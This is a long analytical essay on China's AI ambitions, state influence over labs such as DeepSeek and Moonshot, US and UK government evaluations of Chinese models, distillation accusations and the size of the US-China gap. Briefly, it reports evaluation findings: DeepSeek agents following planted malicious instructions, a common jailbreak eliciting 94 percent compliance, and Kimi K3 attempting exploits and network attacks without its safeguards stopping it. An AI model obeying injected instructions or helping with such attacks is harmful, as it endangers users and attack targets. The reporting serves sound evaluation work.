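China's state spending on AI looks less like a race to AGI than the claim suggests. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for AI, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. OpenAI and its partners intended to spend about $100 billion a year on their Stargate data centres, according to ChinaTalk. Xi did not mention AGI when he led a Politburo study session on AI that April. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* notes that state television called for an "application-oriented approach" in its headline.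 A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* thought that Beijing had chosen to make computing power and data widely available rather than back "handpicked AGI champions".

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia chips is stronger evidence, because restricting purchases can leave Chinese labs with less computing power. After Washington agreed to let China buy the H200, a chip far better than the H20, Beijing required companies to get permission to buy it. According to a Reuters report that Liu cites in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Beijing had given DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent only conditional approval as of early 2026. Graylin later cited remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that suggested Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to Chinese companies.

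A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted it first would hardly stop its best labs from buying chips. It might do so if it expected AGI later, because protecting Huawei's market now could give China more chips in the 2030s. The restrictions are therefore good evidence against a sprint to AGI, but not against a long-term ambition to build it. ChinaTalk also judged that the sceptic had the better case in early 2025, and said that a sudden concentration of resources and a change of tone would together be a sign that this had changed. Beijing's October 2026 proposal to control exports of the largest models shows that it considers them strategic, but it could consider them strategic without racing to AGI.

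### Do the founders?

The claim about founders has the best support. Liang Wenfeng has told both journalists and investors that AGI is DeepSeek's goal. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that AGI is a certainty and that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

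Wu's reasons are commercial. He argued that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on all capital projects in the previous ten. That is a serious commitment, but the data centres would be useful without AGI, and the planned spending of about $17.5 billion a year was less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024.

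Other Chinese executives are less keen. Baidu's Robin Li has said that nobody knows how to reach AGI yet, and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI has backed away from building its own foundation models. Even those who want AGI do not necessarily expect to get there first. In January 2026 Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20 percent.

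The Jamestown Foundation treats Wu's statement as evidence of what "the Party-state" believes, which confuses a company with the government. The headline of The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) has a similar problem. It goes on to say that American companies are racing, so it compares China's national strategy with American businesses. A comparison of companies alone would find people pursuing AGI in both countries.

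### Does the state direct the labs?

The Commission's 2024 report called some Chinese AI efforts "ostensibly private", which suggests that the state is behind them. It cited an estimate that about 60 percent of the financing for Chinese science and technology comes from government-related sources. But that figure is not specific to AI, and the report also quoted researchers who found that most state-guided investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions".

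The evidence of state influence on particular labs is better. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang province screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Graylin says the government has pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

The companies compete in ways that are hard to reconcile with central direction. *Forged in a Knife Fight*, a War on the Rocks article by the former CIA analyst David Lin (2026), describes what Chinese commentators call involution (内卷), competition so fierce that it wears everyone out. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 percent. The companies poach one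 another's researchers, and more than thirty provincial governments back rival companies. Anhui's development plan gives competition with other regions as a reason for the province's investment.

In 2025 Beijing began a campaign to make companies in AI and other industries compete on quality instead of price. If it had been running the labs, it could simply have told them to stop cutting prices. DeepSeek's later price cut suggests that the campaign had little effect on AI.

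David Lin also argues that DeepSeek is being drawn towards the state, partly through funding. In June 2026 he wrote that a state-backed fund was leading DeepSeek's $7.35 billion round. When the round closed, Liang had put in the controlling share himself and the fund had supplied about 2 percent.

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing sometimes seems to direct AI companies and sometimes seems to stand back because leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosen it when they feel weak. Rules were light from 2017 to early 2020, and a crackdown followed. The government relaxed again during an economic slump, after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that companies guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which was practically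 impossible. Baidu and other companies lobbied against the draft, scholars criticised it, and the final rules in July were softer.

This pattern fits the history, but it is based on only a few periods, in which technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together. In 2025, however, DeepSeek restored confidence while the economy stayed weak. Travel restrictions and proposed export controls have followed, so confidence may matter more than growth. Rivalry with the United States could also explain these measures.

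### Manus and the opposite error

It is just as wrong to treat Chinese labs as ordinary private companies that the state could not command. This too can be mirror-imaging by people used to governments that need a court or a new law to stop a business deal. At a 2025 panel described in INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*, a Chinese professor called the local government in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, "responsive but not meddling". That may describe how the city treats most start-ups, but officials in Zhejiang, the province whose capital is Hangzhou, were reportedly vetting DeepSeek's investors that same year.

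Manus is the clearest example of the state's power. The company, which makes AI agents, started in China and later moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion in December 2025. Beijing began a review and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo the deal. According to David Lin, Beijing had never before used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition. Anyone who thought of Manus as simply a Singaporean company would have considered the sale final.

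In 2020 Beijing cancelled the $37 billion share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators. A premier's praise for Alibaba in 2013 hadn't protected Ma's business, and Liang's meetings with Xi and the current premier in early 2025 don't guarantee DeepSeek's safety either.

The Manus case is much weaker evidence that the state runs AI companies from day to day. Manus was able to leave the country and sell itself to an American competitor before Beijing stepped in. Officials decided who could own the company, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they told it what to build.

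### How to tell intervention from direction

Ordinary decisions, such as which model to train next, when to release it and who gets the chips, would be more informative than further cases like Manus, because a government could block a sale whether or not it directed the labs every day. If the state were directing the labs, officials would give instructions before the labs made these decisions, divide the work between companies and move chips from one to another. If the state mostly holds its power in reserve, the labs should duplicate one another's models, undercut one another's prices and hear from officials mainly when they cross a line. Most of the public evidence so far fits the second description.

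The conditions on permits for Nvidia chips could show whether Beijing has begun to direct the labs. If the permits only limit how many chips a company can buy, or make it buy Huawei's as well, they are a way to support Chinese chipmakers. If they require DeepSeek to train a particular model or share its chips with Alibaba, the state is directing research.

DeepSeek's work to run V4 on Huawei chips doesn't show whether the lab is following state direction or its own commercial interests, because a company short of Nvidia chips would do that work anyway. Much stronger evidence of state direction would be a lab giving up a profitable product, or holding back a finished model, because a government plan had assigned that work to a competitor.

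## US government evaluations of DeepSeek and accusations of copying

The US government has published assessments of Chinese labs, some based on far more testing than others. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, released "DeepSeek Unmasked", which called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. That September, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, and its parent agency, NIST, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In May 2026, CAISI published a test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro that put it about eight months behind the best American models.

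| | "DeepSeek Unmasked" | CAISI, September 2025 | CAISI on V4 Pro, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | The committee itself | President Trump's AI Action Plan | Presumably the same plan |
| Measurement | Where the app sends data, how the chatbot answers political questions | Scores, costs, security and censorship, on 19 benchmarks | Scores on nine benchmarks, costs on seven |
| Inference | DeepSeek probably distilled American models | DeepSeek's weaknesses may endanger users and national security | V4 is about eight months behind |
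| Advocacy | Expand export controls | Don't rely on foreign AI | Almost none |

### The House committee's report

Of the committee's claims, the one about user data comes closest to a measurement. Claims Journal (2025) traces it to the security firm Feroot, which found that DeepSeek sent data through systems connected to China Mobile, a telecoms company that the United States barred from its market in 2019. Other security researchers can check this by monitoring the app's traffic. But the finding doesn't apply to a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. It also doesn't show that Chinese spies read the data, although *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) summarised the report as claiming that DeepSeek is "a Chinese espionage tool".

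Outsiders can also test the claim about censorship by asking the chatbot questions. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says DeepSeek manipulates more than 85 percent of its responses to suppress content on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. That figure only makes sense for questions about those subjects, because 85 percent of all responses would include many with nothing to suppress, such as recipes and computer code.

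The committee inferred from the testimony of OpenAI, a competitor, that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had distilled American models. In the passage quoted by Calcalist, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had broken its restrictions to obtain reasoning outputs, which "can be used" for distillation. This is evidence that the employees had the outputs, but not that DeepSeek trained R1 on them.

The finding about chips is weaker still. The summary says that DeepSeek "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted" from export to China. The US government had tightened the rules on Nvidia's H20 the same week the report came out, so DeepSeek could have legally bought chips that were restricted by then.

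The committee's Democrats and Republicans announced the same report on the same day in nearly the same words. The Democrats' announcement, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek "was likely trained" on material unlawfully obtained from American models. The Republican majority's announcement left out "likely". Both misspelled the name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as "Lian Wenfang".

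The report opens with a quotation from an unnamed American AI executive, who said the US lead was "closer to three months" than the 18 months some in the industry claimed. Readers can't tell what the executive was measuring or which company stood to gain. Less than six months later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said CAISI's first evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". The executive's estimate helps the case for tighter controls, while Lutnick's claim of a wide lead helps to sell American AI.

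### CAISI's first evaluation

For the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. With a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

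These measurements matter to anyone who wants to give a DeepSeek model access to email or passwords. Lutnick's summary was much broader, and its phrase "far behind" is right for hacking but wrong for general knowledge. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also lists scores for the earlier models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0 percent, nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89.8 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

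The announcement also said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models". The evidence was a single American model that cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. This shows that DeepSeek wasn't the cheapest choice, but not that American models in general cost less.

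Congress used the evaluation straight away. Axios quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The instructions for CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) refer to the AI systems of "adversaries", and the unit is also meant to help ensure American dominance of international standards. This mandate is a reason to check its choices carefully. Its later reports make that easier because they explain more of the method and don't quote politicians.

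### How CAISI scored V4

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other, ARC-AGI-2 semi-private, is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that a few outside parties may have seen.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
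|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
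| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined score | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

A plain average would treat a hard task like an easy one. CAISI instead used item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from a table of successes and failures. In the version CAISI chose, the probability that a model solves a task is

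p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, p is 50 percent, and if θ exceeds δ by 2, p is about 88 percent. A computer fits the abilities and difficulties to the observed results, so a task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ. CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

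The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e to the power of θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI converts ability into points similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. The V4 evaluation says that a 200-point advantage triples the odds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the method more fully, says that a 400-point advantage multiplies them by ten, so 200 points multiply them by slightly more than three.

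GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4. Its odds of solving a task are therefore about 12 times V4's if odds triple every 200 points (3^2.3), or about 14 times if they rise tenfold every 400 points (10^1.15). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are between 12 and 14 to 1, and it should succeed about 93 percent of the time. Where V4 succeeds one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60 percent of the time. Where V4 already succeeds nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 can gain only about nine percentage points.

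Both models solve almost every problem in the mathematics tests, which is one reason the tests are little help in judging which is better.

### From 800 points to eight months

CAISI plotted the scores of 35 models against their release dates, using 16 benchmarks in all, and drew separate trend lines for the leading American and Chinese models. The American line reaches any given level roughly eight months before the Chinese line. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

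This gap is the time since the leading models reached the trailing model's current level. It does not predict how long DeepSeek will need to match GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's own technical report is more flattering. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek could have gotten this result without reporting any false scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it had set the model up correctly.

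Most of the disagreement comes from three tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. DeepSeek's report included none of these, and it could not have included PortBench, which isn't public. On the other six tests in the table, V4 either beats Opus 4.6 or is within five points of it, much as DeepSeek's report suggests.

V4 may do better on familiar tests because DeepSeek tuned it for them, or because its training data included similar tasks. But V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive, which the later CAISI report describes as public. It may instead be weaker at hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and long programming jobs than at exam questions.

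CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. A tester who runs twenty benchmarks and publishes nine can make a model look good or bad even if every number is accurate. Committing in advance rules out that kind of selection, though CAISI doesn't point to a dated public record of the commitment. A tester could still choose a set that favours one side by guessing the results beforehand. The chart in which CAISI contrasts its results with DeepSeek's shows tests on which V4 lags, so the full table is a better guide.

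### Which objections succeed

Outsiders cannot rerun the private tests, and CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench. This makes the result harder to check but does not justify dismissing it. An outside foundation made ARC-AGI-2, the cyber test is public, and V4 trails on both by about as much as on PortBench. If the private tasks have leaked, they more likely reached the American developers than DeepSeek, because CAISI ran V4 on rented servers under its own control but accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services.

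The token limits are a more serious problem. CAISI allowed each model 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds 0.02. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 400,000 are new, uses 592,000 weighted tokens, which is over the limit for SWE-Bench Verified.

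The limits were the same for every model, but a model that reasons at length may hit them sooner, and customers can afford more tokens from a cheap model. CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of the budget. It hasn't published V4's results with a larger budget, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap would remain. The objection is partly right, but the limits can't explain the gap on the puzzles, for which CAISI lists no such limit.

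Critics of the cost comparison have a better case against the 2025 evaluation than against the 2026 one. For V4, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. This made the comparison harder for DeepSeek because it left only the most competitive American model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 still cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results across the seven ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

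The result depends on the kind of work. V4 cost $1.74 per million new tokens read and $3.48 per million written, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. Reading 100,000 tokens and writing 10,000 would cost 21 cents with V4 and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading 10,000 and writing 100,000 would cost 37 cents with V4 and 46 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Prices also change quickly. With the 75 percent cut that DeepSeek later made permanent, V4 would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks.

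CAISI's statistical method also raises doubts. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which psychologists developed IRT. A school exam may have thousands of students, while CAISI had 35 models. Its formula also gives each model a single ability score, although V4 is nearly level with the best models in mathematics and far behind in hacking. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test of the nine, so for V4 it counted as much as all three mathematics tests together, and a different weighting would change the estimated lag in months.

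CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way for V4's score. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by almost 60 points a month, so 28 points would equal only about two weeks of progress. The difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's figure of eight shows that the choice of tests matters much more.

British testers also found a gap, though a smaller one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI tested only cyber skills, so its result doesn't confirm or refute the eight-month figure, but both governments' testers found that V4 trailed by several months.

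Zhipu also rated GLM-5.2 more highly than CAISI did. The company placed the model's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Its use of the prompt suggests that CAISI was not trying to make the model look bad.

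### The accusations of distillation

A test score can't show how a lab achieved it. In January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details.

In February 2026, OpenAI sent the committee a memo saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had broken the rules to obtain outputs from American models. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, whose report The News International carried.

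OpenAI holds the account records, so it is well placed to know who used its models. But it competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't inspect the records. Even complete records would show only what left OpenAI's servers, not what DeepSeek did with it.

Despite that gap, some advocates spoke with certainty. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. He added that DeepSeek, in its own paper, described using "external data" to improve the model. But external data need not come from OpenAI.

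In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may therefore have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI during the last phase of pre-training. This denial doesn't cover post-training, where a lab would be most likely to use another model's worked answers.

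### Kratsios and Moonshot

By April 2026 the White House was warning that China was distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post that the government had information that Moonshot used distillation from Anthropic's Fable to build K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the post. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the week before.

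Kratsios accepted that labs have legitimate uses for distillation, such as making smaller versions of models, but objected to doing it covertly and at scale to copy American technology. According to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), he published no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. The government may be keeping evidence secret, as it may be for the unnamed official's claim about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips. Days earlier, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that Washington could impose sanctions if proof emerged. Jacob Helberg, by then a State Department official, called Moonshot's conduct "a heist" without waiting for proof.

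Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian. Xian pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is entirely a copy of Fable. It is weaker against what Kratsios wrote, because a lab might use another model's answers in the last weeks of post-training. It also assumes that Moonshot couldn't use Fable before July.

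On 21 July, a day before the accusation, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, had given reporters a more detailed denial. He said that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that its gains came from original work on its architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that he credited a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, with making 20 trillion tokens as useful as 40 trillion. He also described a form of attention that needs less computation for long texts, and a change in how layers pass information to one another that made the model 25 percent more efficient to run. The article calls the attention method "Kimi Linear Tension", apparently a mishearing of "attention".

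Huang was answering rumours, not Kratsios, and he didn't say where K3's post-training data came from. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI acknowledged that distillation could not account for K3's performance, even though he had attacked its open release as bad for the companies that pay for frontier research. Ball had no commercial reason to help Moonshot, so his concession deserves some weight, but it is one person's judgement, reported in Chinese.

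Beijing also rejected the accusation and insisted that Chinese AI had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). A government that wants to look technologically self-reliant would say this whether or not Moonshot had used Fable.

After UK AISI and CAISI jointly found Kimi K3 much weaker than American models at hacking, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers, which contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. That would explain the weakness, but so would Moonshot putting little effort into hacking. DeepSeek V3.1 was also furthest behind in cyber skills nearly a year earlier, when Anthropic's Fable was not yet available to anyone outside the company.

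### Copying and original work

K3 can be both an original design and partly a product of distillation. A lab may invent its own architecture, pre-train the model from random weights, and then teach it to write code or use tools with examples from a stronger model. Huang's account concerns the architecture and early training, while Kratsios's accusation, if true, most likely concerns the later training.

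SiliconANGLE describes distillation as training a smaller model on a larger model's full probabilities, such as a 90 percent chance of one word and 8 percent of another. Outsiders using a closed model usually see only the words it produces. Training on those words can transfer useful behavior and solutions, but it transfers less than training on the full probabilities, and the lab still needs a base model strong enough to learn from them. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

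Whether distillation is theft is a separate dispute. Fortune describes distilling OpenAI's models as a breach of the company's terms of service, and researchers quoted by Shen point out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. A lab could therefore break a contract without stealing anything, and the breach wouldn't make its model any less capable.

To judge a lab's ability, outsiders need to know how much worse its models would be without the borrowed answers. Anthropic could help by letting an independent auditor examine dated records of the accounts it links to Moonshot, and Moonshot could show the same auditor its post-training data. If K3's skills came largely from Fable, Moonshot would struggle to get ahead of the American labs, or to keep up if they managed to cut off its access. Losing access would slow Moonshot very little if Fable's answers made only minor improvements to K3.

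## Kimi K3 and the disagreement over how far behind China is

While people argued about whether Moonshot had copied Fable, they also argued about how many months China's best models were behind America's. Within days of K3's release, estimates of how far it trailed ranged from zero to about eight months.

### Two weeks in July

About a week before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", meaning the level of the best models anywhere. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind pointed to this line and argued that a whole Western consensus, including export controls, rested on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

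Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot conceded in its announcement that K3 still trailed two closed American models overall, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but some people who wrote about K3 that week made stronger claims for it than Moonshot did.

On the day of the release, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that China "appears to be rapidly erasing" America's lead. Soon afterwards, Axios dropped the hedge in the headline of a second article, *China just erased America's AI lead*. That article's main evidence came from users' votes on Arena. K3 ranked first there in front-end coding, building the part of a website that visitors see. In the broader text ranking, it also beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's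 flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June. But Axios wrote that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago", which implies that America still led by some weeks.

On 18 July Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as writing that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", down from the usual estimate of six to eight months. Shen's opening sentence shortens this to "a matter of weeks". In the line under the headline, unnamed "analysts" expect K3 to narrow the gap "within 'weeks'". This turns Fedasiuk's estimate of the gap's size into a forecast of when it will shrink.

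People who follow the models closely were more cautious. Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the gap was six months and thought it was at least four. He also cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about eight months, based mainly on the quality of K3's pre-training.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said after the release that Moonshot's talented small team and strong research had made up for much of its shortage of compute. He added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. His firm's line was still literally true after K3, since Moonshot itself placed the model below the frontier. Moonshot also had to pause new subscriptions, according to Interconnects, probably because it didn't have enough chips. But anyone who took the line to mean that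 Chinese labs couldn't get close to the frontier was wrong.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains how a lab with little compute can stay competitive. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and labs can reconstruct a competitor's methods from public information, so they don't have to repeat all the failed experiments that led to a discovery. This helps a lab follow the leaders much more than it helps it find the next method first.

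### The joint cyber test

On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking skills. One part, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome and scores how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder.

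K3 never reached the most dangerous stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. That difference is too large to be luck, because even a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty.

In the other part, models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models did so six or seven times. With only ten attempts, the average number of steps is better evidence than the number of complete attacks. The network had no active defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-run company's.

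The two institutes also plotted an overall cyber score for K3, but this is much less certain. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a few tests and based the score on ExploitBench alone. Other models' scores cover more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The 100-million-token limit on each network attack may also have reduced K3's performance if the model needs more tokens than its competitors.

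The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with K3's strong results on "key benchmarks" ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But K3's best-known wins were in tasks such as web design, and Amodei was talking about hacking. The joint test is better evidence of the gap he described because it measured hacking, although the institutes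 did not convert the difference into months.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the test publicly, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, backed him, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop, that American models were still ahead, and that the gap was even larger counting unreleased models. They were right that America led, but a hacking test could not establish a general lead, nor could votes on web pages show that it had disappeared.

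Sacks drew the same policy conclusion from K3's strength and from its weakness. A week before the test, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quoted him calling for "permissionless innovation" in response to the new model. After the test, he said America's lead showed that Trump's light regulation was working.

In June the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to another outlet's unnamed sources. If the report is right, officials made an exception for K3, and the result suited them. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and British testers put their names to them too. But outsiders can't know whether CAISI has unpublished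 results that would have suited officials less.

### Earlier swings between alarm and dismissal

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model and used only some of its parameters at a time, while GPT-3 used all of them, so their parameter counts were a poor guide to which model was better. Some Western commentators still took the larger number as a sign that China was pulling ahead, and few outsiders could try Wu Dao for themselves.

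In June 2023 Jeffrey Ding of the ChinAI newsletter, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao argued in Foreign Affairs that Americans were overestimating Chinese language models, which were behind and depended heavily on foreign research. They also argued that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI at home. Their case was sound on the evidence of the time, but later readers could easily take a description of 2023 as permanently true.

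Some people overcorrected. DW writes that China had been "up to five years behind" before its models caught up to within a few months. Yet Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by more than 14. Some insiders already estimated the gap in months. According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said her company had told senior US officials before DeepSeek's advance that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. The release of R1 in January 2025 was bound to shock anyone who thought China was several years behind.

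thezvi counts ten moments between R1 and K3 that could have caused similar alarm, including Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4. One of them was OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed some people and so made China look closer. He also points out that R1 had advantages that had little to do with its ability. It came with a free app that showed its reasoning, and it came out shortly before a series of American releases.

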